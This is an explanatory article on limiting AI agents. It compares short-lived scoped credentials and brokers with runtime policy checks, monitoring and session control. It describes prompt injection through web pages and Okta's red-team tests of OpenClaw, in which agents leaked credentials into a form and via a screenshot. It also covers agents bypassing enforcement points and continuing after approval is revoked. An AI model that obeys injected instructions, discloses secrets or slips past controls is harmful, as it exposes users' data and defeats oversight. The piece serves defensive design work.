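# Runtime monitoring and session control of AI agents compared with credential issuance

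## Two ways to limit what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software such as a database, a web browser, a payment service or an email account. Each request it makes to a tool is a tool call. Organisations that use agents can limit them in two ways. They can control what an agent has before it starts, by giving it an identity, a credential and a set of permissions, or they can control what it does while it works, by checking its actions, monitoring its behaviour and stopping it if necessary. Most writers on the subject want some of both, so they disagree mainly about which control the others depend on and where effort should go first.

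The question is hard because of how an agent works. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes roughly this process. The agent takes in instructions, uses them to fetch more context from other systems, processes the results, perhaps takes an action, and returns a response. It may call the model many times, each time with new data. Because the model picks each step after getting the result of the last one, nobody can write down the sequence beforehand. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may differ, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports tasks that ran from a handful of steps to thousands.

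Older access controls were designed for more predictable actors than AI agents. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), an article from Auth0, which sells login and identity services, describes two such actors, neither of which resembles an agent: a person at a screen, who does fairly predictable things for a limited time, and a back-end program whose workflow is fixed in code.

### The quarterly report

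Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to prepare a quarterly report. The agent reads customer records, queries a financial database, looks up competitors on the web, draws some charts and emails the result outside the company. The company has permitted every one of these steps because the agent could not do the job without them. Yet the email may carry customer data to people who have no right to it. A database read and an email are each harmless alone, but doing one after the other can cause a breach, which is why the agent's execution path, the ordered record of its steps, is central to the argument.

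The execution path shows that the agent had sensitive material available when it wrote the email, but not whether the email included any of it. A report that contains only totals leaks nothing, while the same report with a customer table attached is a breach. A filter that scans the email might catch an identity number, but it cannot detect that a bland paragraph is based on a confidential record the agent opened ten minutes earlier.

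The web lookup adds a different danger, prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in material and follows them as if they came from its user. A competitor's page could contain a hidden instruction to attach the full customer list. Visiting the page would not change the agent's permissions.

### The life of the task

The company first registers the agent, recording its purpose, owner, risk level and tools. In the design that Kaptein and colleagues propose, the register also holds a cryptographic hash of the agent's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the prompt or the tools. A check at registration can block an undocumented or altered agent before it does anything, but it cannot show what the agent will do with this quarter's figures.

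The next step is authentication, in which the agent proves its identity by presenting a credential, such as a key, a certificate or a token. In many deployments, users make the mistake of giving the agent a personal password or key, and afterwards nobody can tell from the records whether the user or the agent took an action. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* calls for each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. Authentication lets the company refuse an impostor or a retired agent and trace later actions to the right agent.

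Authorisation is the decision about what an authenticated actor may do. In the example, a finance manager delegates some of her authority to the agent so that it can act on her behalf. A server then issues an access token, usually under the OAuth 2.0 standard. The token is a credential that a service accepts as proof of permission, and it usually has an expiry time. It carries a scope, which is a named set of permissions. The company can limit the agent by granting access to the financial database but not to external email, or by having the token expire after a few minutes.

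The agent now begins to make tool calls. In a well-built system, as Auth0 describes it, the model only produces the request. A separate program decides whether to permit the call, obtains the credential and makes the call itself, so the model has no keys to reveal to an attacker. Auth0 acknowledges that many real systems leave keys within the model's reach. The surrounding program is an enforcement point, a place where the system can stop an action it decides to refuse. The database can be another, because it can check the token itself. A runtime authorisation is a decision to allow, change or refuse one proposed action, made just before it takes effect. Preparing the report can involve several of these decisions, and by the time the agent proposes the email, a rule can take the earlier reads into account.

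For each step, the system logs what the agent asked for, on whose authority, and what came back. Monitoring means analyzing these logs to find conduct that is harmful, unusual or outside the task. Logging alone does not stop such conduct, but there is little to monitor without it.

The task ends when the report goes out, when the agent fails, or when somebody halts it. Session control is the power to pause, narrow, redirect or end the work while it is under way. *Sessions Are Not Missions*, McGuinness's essay on how agents keep running, describes a case much like the quarterly report. A user approves a financial report, discovers part-way through that the numbers are stale, and revokes the approval. The agent carries on because its next step is already queued, its credentials are still valid, and nothing in its stored state records that the approval was revoked. Stopping such an agent takes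 more than revocation, which is the withdrawal of a credential or permission before it expires.

Real systems do not always keep these stages in order. In Auth0's own example, a support agent holds no token for refunds until it tries to make one. The agent has a limit of $50, so if it tries to refund $75, the policy check fails and the system asks a person for approval before issuing a token. Issuing a credential is then a decision about a single action in the middle of a task. Credentials and runtime control therefore differ partly in timing, but more in how much the decision takes into account. It can depend only on who the agent is and what kind of action it requests, or also on the details of the request and what happened earlier.

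### Two meanings of "session"

People in this field use "session" in two senses. A login session is the period during which a service treats a user as signed in. An agent session is the period and stored state in which an agent works on a task, including pauses and resumptions. Solace, a software company, uses the second sense in its documentation, which defines a session as a lasting conversation thread with the message history, the tool calls and their results, the user's identity, and saved values that tools can read and change. The agent reads this record at the start of every turn because the model would otherwise have no memory of earlier messages.

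McGuinness distinguishes this kind of working session from a login, browser or OAuth session, and he gives a longer list of what it contains: files, checkpoints, cached credentials, queues of pending work and links to any sub-agents. Session control acts on the working session, which may survive with usable tokens inside it after the finance manager signs out and her login session ends.

### Before the action, after it, and the end of the session

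"Runtime" covers at least three different controls, and a buyer who asks for "runtime security" could get any of them. The email at the end of the report illustrates the differences. A decision before the action can refuse the email, or hold it for approval, because the agent has read customer records, so the data stays inside the company. Detection after the action finds the email in the log and raises an alert. The company can then warn its customers and correct the rule, but it cannot recall the email. Ending the session prevents the agent's next actions, such as a second email to another address, but does not undo the email already sent.

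Kaptein and colleagues distinguish sharply between a check before execution, which can prevent a violation, and a check afterwards, which can only detect and record it. They treat the later check as a fallback, though it is sometimes the only one available, for instance when a company uses another firm's agent service that provides logs but no way to intercept actions. The distinction is surely right for a single action, but it is less clear over a whole task, because detecting one step can help prevent a later one. A monitor might flag an unusually large read of customer records, and if the alert triggers an immediate response, the session may end before the agent sends the email. The response has to be very fast, since an agent can send an email in very little time.

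Checks before the action catch only what passes through the enforcement point. An agent that can write and run code might bypass them by contacting the mail server directly. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the agent stays within the controlled environment, and they do not claim to have proved that it will.

### Credentials and runtime control compared

| | Credential issuance | Runtime control |
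|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Who is this agent, for whom does it act, and what may it reach? | Should this action, or this task, go ahead now? |
| When | Before the task, and again at each request for a new token | Before each tool call, or during and after the work |
| Information available | Identity, owner, stated purpose, permissions requested | The proposed action and its contents, the steps so far, any change in approval |
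| What it can prevent | Whole kinds of action, such as all external email | A particular action or sequence, such as external email after a read of customer records; further work once the session ends |
| How it fails | The scope is too broad; a thief uses the token; permitted steps add up to harm | The agent avoids the enforcement point; the rule is missing or wrong; the alert comes too late |

Kaptein and colleagues state the main limit of permissions: "Access control prevents action categories; it cannot prevent action sequences." This seems a fair description of most current systems, and they qualify the claim that way themselves. But permissions can still help prevent the leak in the example. The company could withhold external email from the agent and have an employee send the finished report, though this gives up some of the automation. It could also split the work between two agents,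 one that reads the customer records and produces totals, and another that has the totals and the email account but no access to the records. The split works only if nothing but totals passes between them. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar problem at a bank, where two agents on either side of an information barrier each stay within their permissions but together breach the barrier.

If the program that makes runtime control decisions fails, the company must either halt every agent or let them run unchecked. Withholding permission does not have this drawback.

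### Four views, and where they part

The argument for narrow credentials is that an agent cannot misuse access it does not have. NIST warns that agents with broad access may try unexpected routes to a goal and do damage on the way, such as deleting whole datasets. It recommends short-lived, tightly scoped tokens.

Supporters of deciding on each action as the agent proposes it begin their argument with the quarterly report. Kaptein and colleagues argue that when earlier steps determine whether an action breaks a rule, only a check made during the work can enforce that rule. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a company that makes a product for such checks.

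McGuinness argues for controlling the running session. He says that permission to begin a task does not cover continuing it for three days, and that an agent resuming after a pause should first have to establish that the approved purpose still applies.

The argument for monitoring behaviour is that it can catch problems fixed rules miss. For example, an agent's behaviour may drift in small steps, each of which the rules allow. Kaptein and colleagues favour deciding on each action, but they list this drift as an unsolved problem and suggest comparing an agent's record over many runs.

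Few people hold only one of these views. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to a NIST request for information, lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among the many respondents that want distinct agent identities, scoped permissions and very fast revocation. CrowdStrike, Elastic, Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum ask for at least one enforcement layer outside the model that applies fixed rules, which is compatible with the first group's requests. The summary also cites evidence that adaptive attacks got past defences against injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time, which is a reason not to rely on the model to refuse. NIST's ten design tenets of October 2026, as described in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, likewise combine minimal, temporary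 access with tamper-evident records, and separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

The remaining disagreements are more specific. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set "least privilege", the smallest set of permissions that will do the job, for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. A supporter of narrow credentials can answer by issuing less at a time and more often, but a supporter of per-action decisions doubts that permissions alone can capture what matters. Another disagreement is over whether to judge one call, a sequence of calls, the whole task, or a pattern over hundreds of tasks. A third is whether quick detection is good enough, which probably depends on the action, since a company can delete a bad draft but cannot unsend an email. The last is over fixed rules. Kaptein and colleagues want the same input always to produce the same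 decision, so that an auditor can reproduce it, while a monitor that looks for unusual conduct has to work with likelihoods and will sometimes raise a false alarm.

Both approaches depend on other controls. A rule written for the reporting agent is of little use if five agents share its key. Revoking a token has no effect if no service checks whether it is still valid, and an alert can't stop an agent if nobody has the power to end the session.

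## The case for narrow, short-lived credentials

The main argument for putting credentials first is that an agent can't reveal a password it never received or use a permission it was never given, whatever a malicious web page tells it to do. Kirk and Daly (2026) make this point in *Phishing the agent*, a research post from the identity company Okta: "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given." A monitor, by contrast, has to judge correctly every time a risky request comes up, and so does a guardrail (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests). SC Media, a security news outlet, adds that guardrails act too late, because the model already has the credential by the time it has to refuse.

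In *AI Agent Threat Response*, McDaniel (2026) argues that an agent using a valid key looks normal until its actions add up to something dangerous, and that at machine speed it may have used the key before anyone notices. He would therefore reduce what agents can access before adding monitoring. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys. He grants that monitoring can catch harmful sequences of permitted steps, such as a coding agent reading a key from a settings file and then sending it somewhere.

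The argument is sound but easy to overstate, because somebody still has to decide which credentials each agent gets, and can get that wrong. The advantage is that people can make the decision in advance, write it down and test it, and an attacker who controls what the agent reads can't persuade them to change it.

### Current practice

NIST's August 2026 post mostly lists old mistakes that agents have revived. Besides the shared passwords described earlier, it covers API keys, which are fixed strings that a program sends to a service with each request. An API key doesn't prove who is sending it, it usually gives access to everything the service offers, and developers often leave it in plain text in configuration files and logs. A long-lived access token may have a limited scope, but it is usually a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it.

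The post also warns that moving to a modern authorisation system doesn't cure excess permissions, since a company can issue an overly broad role through new software as easily as through old. A common case is an agent that runs on an employee's laptop under her account and can do whatever she can.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives examples from the foundation's members. Private equity firms have assistants that vet acquisitions by logging in to email and document stores as partners of the firm. Insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Some companies keep tokens with four-month lifetimes in vaults for agents to use. The foundation doesn't estimate how common any of this is. McDaniel cites GitGuardian's research on Shai-Hulud, a credential-stealing campaign, which found that 44%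 of the machines compromised in the second wave held more than ten secrets. Attackers had already broken into those machines, so a typical laptop may hold fewer.

### Okta's tests of OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program launched in November 2025, can read and write files, fetch web pages and, if the user allows it, run commands. Kirk and Daly ran it on several language models and tried social engineering, direct prompt injection, and injection through material the agent reads.

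The most striking leak happened without an attacker. The agent was told to fill in an inquiry form on a test website for an imaginary pie business, and it pasted its entire credential store into the email field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token. It was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model that its makers designed to work without the usual refusals.

A second test used Claude Sonnet 4.6. It assumed that the user had given OpenClaw full access to the computer, including Apple's Keychain password store, and that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account used to control the agent. The attacker asked for an OAuth token but told the agent not to show it in the chat, and the agent agreed to display it in a terminal window instead. The attacker then reset the agent, so that it forgot what it had displayed, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted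 the screenshot, which showed the token, in the chat. In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens, and immediately warned that the user should revoke it.

These demonstrations don't establish how often such leaks happen. Kirk and Daly don't give the number of runs or the failure rates, and they report that agents built on Claude models often noticed malicious prompts. They also didn't repeat the attacks on an agent with brokered or short-lived credentials, so the remedy is supported only by argument. That argument is very strong for the pie shop, because an agent without the credentials couldn't have pasted them. It is weaker for the Telegram attack, because someone who controls the agent doesn't need to steal its token and can tell the agent to use it.

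### How the report agent gets its tokens

Suppose the company from the quarterly report example does all this properly. It first establishes which program is running. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE, the software that implements it, as one way to identify agents. The platform checks that the right software is running in the right place, a step known as attestation, and then issues the report agent a short-lived identity document that names it, instead of a password. For high-risk agents, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, also ties the identity to a signed record of the code and the model, so an agent with a swapped model fails the check. An agent that has just read an injected instruction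 still passes, because its software hasn't changed.

Next, the finance manager signs in and approves the task, and the OAuth server issues an access token that identifies both her and the agent. The field `sub` (subject) identifies the person whose authority is in use, and `act.sub` (actor) identifies the agent using it. A service can then check the permissions of both and record in its log which one acted. However, McGuinness (2026) finds that the standards offer no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, which forces companies to rely on proprietary conventions. The paper, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a fix.

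That first token is too broad to hand to a database, so the agent exchanges it for a narrower one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the protocol for doing this. The software company Descope explains that the result depends on what the agent presents. If the agent submits only the manager's token, the result is impersonation, and the new token doesn't mention the agent. If it also submits a token of its own, the server can issue one that identifies both the manager and the agent.

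The company can narrow the new token further with Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that replaces a coarse label such as "read finance data" with structured details of which tables, quarter and recipients are allowed. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) gives a detailed example. Its token for a research agent states the task and its purpose, permits web searches only on listed domains and at 50 requests an hour, and lets the agent create drafts but requires human approval to publish them. The profile is one person's proposal, and it expired in August 2026. A request limit for short-lived tokens also needs to be counted across all of them, but Cruz counts requests per token and recommends clearing the count when the token expires. An agent that gets a new token every five minutes could therefore make 600 requests an hour under a limit of 50.

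The third measure is to tie the token to a key, usually with the DPoP standard. The agent's software creates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key with its token request, and the server binds the token to that public key. Every later request must carry a fresh proof, signed with the private key, that covers the request type, the destination address, the time and a hash of the token. A thief with only the token can't produce this proof. But Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that malicious code running inside a browser application can use the key without extracting it, and that the only feasible defence at that level is most likely to keep such code out. This limit matters a great deal for agents, because an agent acting on an injected instruction is in a similar position as the rightful holder of the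 key.

When the agent queries the database, the request may pass through several internal services. If each of them receives the agent's access token, any of them can leak it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft standard, has the first service swap the access token for a signed token that describes this one request. Every later service checks the signature and passes the token on unchanged. In the draft's example, the token covers an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. If a compromised service changed 100 to 10,000, the signature check at the next service would fail.

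Transaction tokens work only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules, so they can't accompany the report out of the company. A thief inside the domain can also reuse a stolen token until it expires. Services can prevent this by keeping track of the token identifiers they have seen, but according to the draft, this isn't always feasible when several copies of a service share no memory.

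The agent and the services behind it might then hold the following tokens. The values are illustrative.

| | Delegation token | Database token | Transaction token | Email token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for (`sub`) | Finance manager | Finance manager | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Who uses it | Report agent | Report agent | Services behind the database gateway | Report agent |
| Accepted by (`aud`) | Token server | Database gateway | The company's internal systems | Mail service |
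| Permits | Preparing the third-quarter report | Reading revenue and cost totals for the quarter | One query: revenue by region | Sending to three named recipients |
| Tied to the agent's key | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expires after | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

The OpenID Foundation recommends token lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations. A task can easily take longer, so the agent must be able to renew its tokens, but unlimited renewal has the same effect as issuing a long-lived key. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Artis (2026) sets a default lifetime of five minutes, limits the number of renewals, and does not allow a renewal to add permissions.

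### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Even a token that expires in five minutes must be kept secret until then, and an agent that holds it can paste it into a form. Brokered access, as in Auth0's design, prevents this because a separate program, the broker, holds the credential and makes the call for the agent. The OpenID Foundation reports that some companies run gateways solely to keep API keys away from agents, because as of March 2026 most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required such keys for direct access to their models.

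Some writers use "broker" for a weaker arrangement. In Artis's design, the broker checks what the agent needs against the maximum access the application is allowed, then gives the agent a token that works only with a private key the agent also holds. A stolen token is useless without the key, but an agent that can read both can disclose both. Keeping the key in protected hardware, as the OpenID Foundation recommends, removes much of that risk. Okta's line about secrets agents were never given is literally true only of the first arrangement, where the agent receives neither the token nor the key.

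A password vault doesn't work as a broker if the agent can open it. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched a Wi-Fi password from Keychain and sent it to the attacker. The agent had access because the user had previously clicked "always allow".

A broker that holds credentials for hundreds of agents is a better target for attackers than any single agent, and when it fails, all of those agents stop. It also can't detect by itself whether a permitted query is sensible.

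### How long a stolen token stays usable

Artis puts a number on the benefit of short lifetimes. A company runs 100 agents at once. Each task takes two minutes, but the agents use ordinary OAuth tokens that last 15, so every token stays valid for 13 minutes after its work is done. With 1,000 rounds of tasks a day, Artis arrives at 21,666 agent-hours a day in which a stolen token would still work:

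100 agents × 1,000 tasks × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes ≈ 21,666 hours

The multiplication is right, but a thousand two-minute tasks, run one after another, would take more than 33 hours, not a day. An agent running continuously can complete 720 a day, which lowers the total to 15,600 hours. This means that at any moment about 650 tokens are valid for work that has already finished. That is still a lot of tokens, so the correction doesn't weaken the argument much.

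With Artis's default of five minutes, the leftover time falls to three minutes per task and the total to 3,600 hours. Artis says the leftover time falls to nearly zero, but that requires the system to cancel each token as soon as its task ends. The calculation also leaves out the 2,400 hours a day in which the 100 agents are using their tokens, when a thief could steal one just as easily.

These figures measure how long a stolen token would stay usable, not how often tokens are stolen or what a thief could do with one. A token that can transfer money does its damage in a second, while an hour's access to last quarter's revenue totals may do none. An automated attacker would probably use a token immediately, so cutting its life from 15 minutes to five would achieve little, and the scope and the key would matter more.

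### Agents that delegate to agents

The report agent may pass the charts to a second agent, which needs only the totals. The Coalition for Secure AI says that permissions should narrow with each delegation and must never exceed the delegator's. It also wants a limit on the length of the delegation chain. Artis proposes that each delegation leave a signed record of who authorised whom and for what, which any service can check without consulting a central register.

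Without narrowing, delegation chains tend to accumulate permissions. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of one agent with access to email and another with access to financial systems. An agent that can impersonate both has the access of both. Cruz's profile limits the length of the chain by giving the original token a depth of 0 and adding one at each exchange. A service must refuse a token that is deeper than its stated maximum. The server must also reduce privileges at each exchange, but Cruz accepts any of several reductions, including a shorter lifetime. The chart agent could therefore receive every permission the report agent has, for slightly less time, without violating the profile. To prevent this, a company has to require fewer permissions at each exchange.

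Even then, the rules govern tokens but not the text that agents send each other, so two agents can still breach a barrier together, as in the earlier bank example. As a remedy, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests marking an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data and barring it from outside services until someone clears the mark. This requires tracking what the agent has done, which a credential issued at the start can't do.

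### When a valid token is enough protection

The main objection to relying on credentials is that a misled or mistaken agent can do harm with access it legitimately has. TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* describes a test by the security company Varonis, which connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox and Google's office tools. The agent blocked malicious links and applications, but it granted access to sensitive material when a request seemed urgent, so nobody had to steal a token. Cruz accepts that his own profile doesn't control the model and can only limit the effect of an injection.

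Supporters argue that a narrow token still caps the damage. Whether that is enough depends on how high the cap is, which companies can easily misjudge. In Artis's design, the program that launches the agent declares what the agent needs. If that program is itself a model that has read a malicious page, it can request anything up to the application's maximum, so that maximum is the effective cap. NIST adds that even a tightly limited agent may exploit a software flaw or find an abandoned credential, in which case the cap depends on how well the company maintains its other systems and credentials.

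In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, an invoice agent may make payments of up to 5,000 on behalf of an accounts analyst, to approved suppliers, when a risk score is below 70. The 5,000 limit can mislead because it applies to each payment and not to the total, so a hundred payments would come to 500,000. A daily limit on the total would cap what the agent could spend in a day. The list of approved suppliers probably protects the company more than the payment limit does, since the company has a fair chance of getting money back from firms it knows.

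The worst damage the report agent can do depends almost entirely on which permissions it holds together. If it can read customer records and email anyone, it could send the full customer list to a stranger, and a two-minute token wouldn't prevent this because sending an email takes a second. If it can read only totals and email only three named people, the worst case is a wrong or premature report sent to people who were going to receive one anyway. That could be embarrassing, but most companies could tolerate it.

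A narrow credential is enough when the company could absorb or reverse the worst total harm the agent could do by repeating actions and combining its permissions. Plenty of useful work meets that test, such as drafting documents or querying totals. Other work can come closer to it with some effort. A customer support agent has to read private records and write to people outside the company, but a token that opens one customer's record at a time limits a leak to that customer. An agent that investigates security alerts across the whole company is harder to confine because it has to look everywhere. For high-risk agents like that one, the Coalition for Secure AI asks for continuous evaluation and human approval on top of short-lived credentials.

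## The case for deciding each action as it is proposed

The report agent has to read customer records and send email outside the company. If one agent does both, a list of permissions can't allow the job while preventing the agent from leaking the records by email, because the job and the leak use the same permitted steps. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that a rule about the order of actions has to be checked just before each action takes effect.

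They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent and its registered details. P is the execution path so far, in which each step has a type, an input and an output. The proposed action, s, has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is the shared state, meaning facts about all the company's agents that no single path contains, such as which agents have read files on one side of an information barrier. The result is supposed to be the probability that the action would break the policy.

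Static access control is the same function without the path, the contents of the action or the shared state as inputs. It looks up the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. The structured tokens described in the previous section can also limit recipients and database tables, but they still leave out the path. Instructions in a prompt don't count as a policy in this scheme because they make a bad path less likely but don't evaluate the action before it happens.

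### Scoring the report email

Suppose the company labels its data from 0 to 5 for sensitivity, and customer records are a 3. One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies applies whenever an action sends data outside. It divides the highest label the agent has read so far by the top of the scale, so the email scores 3/5, or 0.6. Another policy discourages very long tasks, with a score that rises steadily and reaches 1 at a maximum number of steps. If the agent has taken 10 steps out of a permitted 50, that policy gives 0.2. The engine then works out the chance that the email breaks at least one policy:

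1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68

A static permission check gives 0 because the agent is allowed to send external email. If the agent had taken a different path and read only public data with a label of 0, the same email at the same step would score 0.2 under the two policies.

The company decides what to do with each score. In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, the engine can allow the action, block it and end the task, or "steer", which includes asking a person for approval. If the company holds every action that scores above 0.5 for approval, the finance manager must approve the report email before it is sent.

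Her approval becomes part of the path, but the sensitivity policy doesn't take approvals into account, so the email still scores 0.68 and the engine holds it again. A working system would have to include approvals in that policy. The policy also gives 0.6 to a report containing only totals, because its score depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains.

### A small record in place of the whole path

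An engine that reread thousands of steps before every action would be slow. Kaptein and colleagues avoid this by keeping a few running values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity label so far, whether a person has approved, and the number of steps. Updating these values takes the same time however long the task has run, and they say this loses no information needed for any of their eight example policies. *ActGov* (2026) similarly reduces the history to a finite set of records before each decision to allow or deny an action.

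Three of the eight policies depend only on the agent's registration, so the engine can check them once, before the task starts. One of these restricts an agent to certain hours, and a single check seems too little for it, because an agent that starts shortly before those hours end could work through the night.

The record contains only the facts that somebody chose in advance to track. For example, a highest label of 3 doesn't show whose records the agent read, so it can't support a rule that lets the agent email customers their own data. Another weakness is that updates to the shared state in Kyvvu's product take time to spread between agents, so the engine may miss a breach of an information barrier when many agents run at once.

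### What the scores are worth

The paper reports no experiment, so 0.68 is not a measured probability. A label of 3 out of 5 is a rank, so if the company switched to a ten-point scale and put customer records at 8, the score would rise to 0.8 with no change in the risk. Kaptein and colleagues concede that Kyvvu's scores indicate severity and that nobody has calibrated them against real violations. Calibrating them would take a large set of recorded tasks in which people had marked the violations.

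The formula for combining scores also assumes that violations of different policies are independent. Even if 0.6 and 0.2 were true probabilities, the chance of at least one violation could be anything from 0.6, if the second occurs only with the first, to 0.8, if they never occur together. With more policies, the error can be much larger. Twenty policies that each score 0.05 combine to 0.64, even if all twenty scores reflect the same minor fact and the true probability is 0.05. The authors acknowledge that a large set of policies may block an action that no single policy would.

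These problems matter less because most useful policies don't need probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues themselves expect the large majority of policies to be yes-or-no rules, such as "no external email after a read of customer records unless a person has approved". The case for checking the path is stronger when it doesn't depend on probabilities.

### Older access control already used history

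Access control research has taken past actions into account for decades, though Kaptein and colleagues are right about the fixed scopes and role lists that most companies use. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described the Chinese Wall policy, designed for financial firms with competing clients. An analyst may start with any client's files, but after opening one oil company's files she can't open its competitors' files. In 2000 Fred Schneider described security automata, simple state machines that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step isn't permitted. One of his examples forbids sending a message after reading a file, which is almost exactly the report agent's problem. In the early 2000s Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's UCON model added conditions that change during use and checks that continue after access begins.

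*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) names security automata and UCON among the forerunners of its design. Agents add a practical reason to use these ideas widely, since nobody can list an agent's steps beforehand.

Schneider's work also shows that a monitor that sees the steps of one run can't in general determine whether a file influenced an email, because that depends on what the agent would have written without the file. The monitor can enforce "no email after the read", but a path rule has to either stop some harmless emails or let some leaks through.

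Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing policy engines can't simply be extended to agents, partly because they judge each request separately and become slow and error-prone when given the session's history. This seems too strong. If the history can be reduced to three running values, another program can keep them and pass them to an ordinary engine with each request. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the difficulty more fairly. Enough custom code can make an ordinary rule take account of a limited history, but each company then writes its own version, and the result is hard to audit or reuse.

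### A credential for a single action

Suppose the token server examines the path, the text of the email, the recipients and the shared state before it issues a token. The token permits the agent to send this one email, with this exact text, once, in the next ten seconds. The server has evaluated Kaptein and colleagues' function with all four inputs, so it has made a runtime authorisation decision, even though it issues the result as a credential.

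Bhadane and colleagues propose something close to this for insurance and lending. Their controller issues an "allowance" for an action, tied to the facts the approval was based on, and cancels it if a relevant fact changes. They have tried the design only on a scripted replay of 42 cases.

An ordinary credential differs from a runtime decision mainly because it covers many actions instead of one. When the server issues a five-minute token for the mail service, it commits the company to every email the agent sends in that time, though nobody has seen any of them yet. This difference disappears if the token covers only one action.

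Some differences remain even then. The mail service itself checks for a valid token, so an agent that bypasses the company's gateway and its decisions still has nothing the service will accept. But a token is always used some time after it is issued, and the approval can become outdated in between. A token also can't rewrite an email or inspect the reply.

A server that issues single-action tokens can evaluate the agent's path only if it receives a report of every step, so the company has to build most of a runtime control system to supply those reports.

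### Checks that an agent can skip

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent asks the policy engine for a decision but could skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without passing through the engine. They consider only enforced compliance a real guarantee.

Checking an action in advance controls an agent only if the agent can't act without approval, and several published designs may not ensure this. In Kaptein and colleagues' account of Kyvvu's product, agents call the engine before each step, so the guarantee depends on whether the surrounding software makes that call unavoidable. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a system that returns the decision to the agent, "which proceeds or does not". They call the decision a control because it comes before the effect,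 but an agent that also holds a key to the mail service can receive a refusal and send the email anyway.

Bhadane and colleagues close this gap. In their design, a broker holds the credentials, as in the previous section, but it also needs a current allowance before it acts. A runtime check therefore usually depends on keeping the credentials away from the agent, which is a substantial argument for starting with credentials.

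### Actions that nobody listed

A rule has to name the action it governs, but an agent may try actions that nobody has named. Oswal and Cadeddu treat this problem as central. Their five primitives are discovery (which agents exist), identity, governance (the decision before each action), attestation (a record that outsiders can verify) and supply chain (what the agent is made of, and whether that has changed). The governance primitive denies by default, so it refuses any action that no policy permits.

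The customer defines the list of actions, since a software vendor can't predict what each company's agents will do. If a support agent tries to refund an order and the company has never defined refunds, the system refuses and records the attempt where an operator can see it. The operator can then define the action and write a policy for it. Oswal and Cadeddu describe this process as a loop.

The system keeps one row for each type of unknown action rather than one for each attempt, because a refused agent may retry until it fills the table. It stores field names but never their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. These are sensible design choices, but Oswal and Cadeddu, who work at Aurite AI, the company building the system, have run it only in private pilots and report no measured outcomes.

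Denying by default also works less well when the names of allowed actions are broad. If the agent has a general tool for running shell commands, the list may contain a single entry, "run command", which covers almost everything. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading any file that the agent copied from a sensitive source and hasn't rewritten since. A policy can express this rule exactly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. With a general shell tool, each event is just a string of text, so the policy can only approximate the rule.

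The opposite mistake is to name an action too narrowly. A rule that requires approval for external email might miss an agent that shares the same file through a public link. Tallam recommends attaching the approval to the capability of sending data outside the company, so that every way of doing so triggers the same check.

### Outcomes other than allow and deny

Tallam's architecture has one "reasoning plane" that makes the decision and four others (network, identity, endpoint and data) that carry it out with the company's existing equipment. Refusing an action outright may waste an hour of good work, but the decision can take six forms besides yes or no. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the quarterly report.

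| Outcome | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition resolves | Hold the email while a scanner checks the attachment |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person or a higher authority | Ask the finance manager |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Remove access to customer records for the rest of the task |
| Modify | Rewrites the action before it takes effect | Replace customer names with codes |
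| Defer | Waits for a later event, up to a deadline | Send only after the accounts close |
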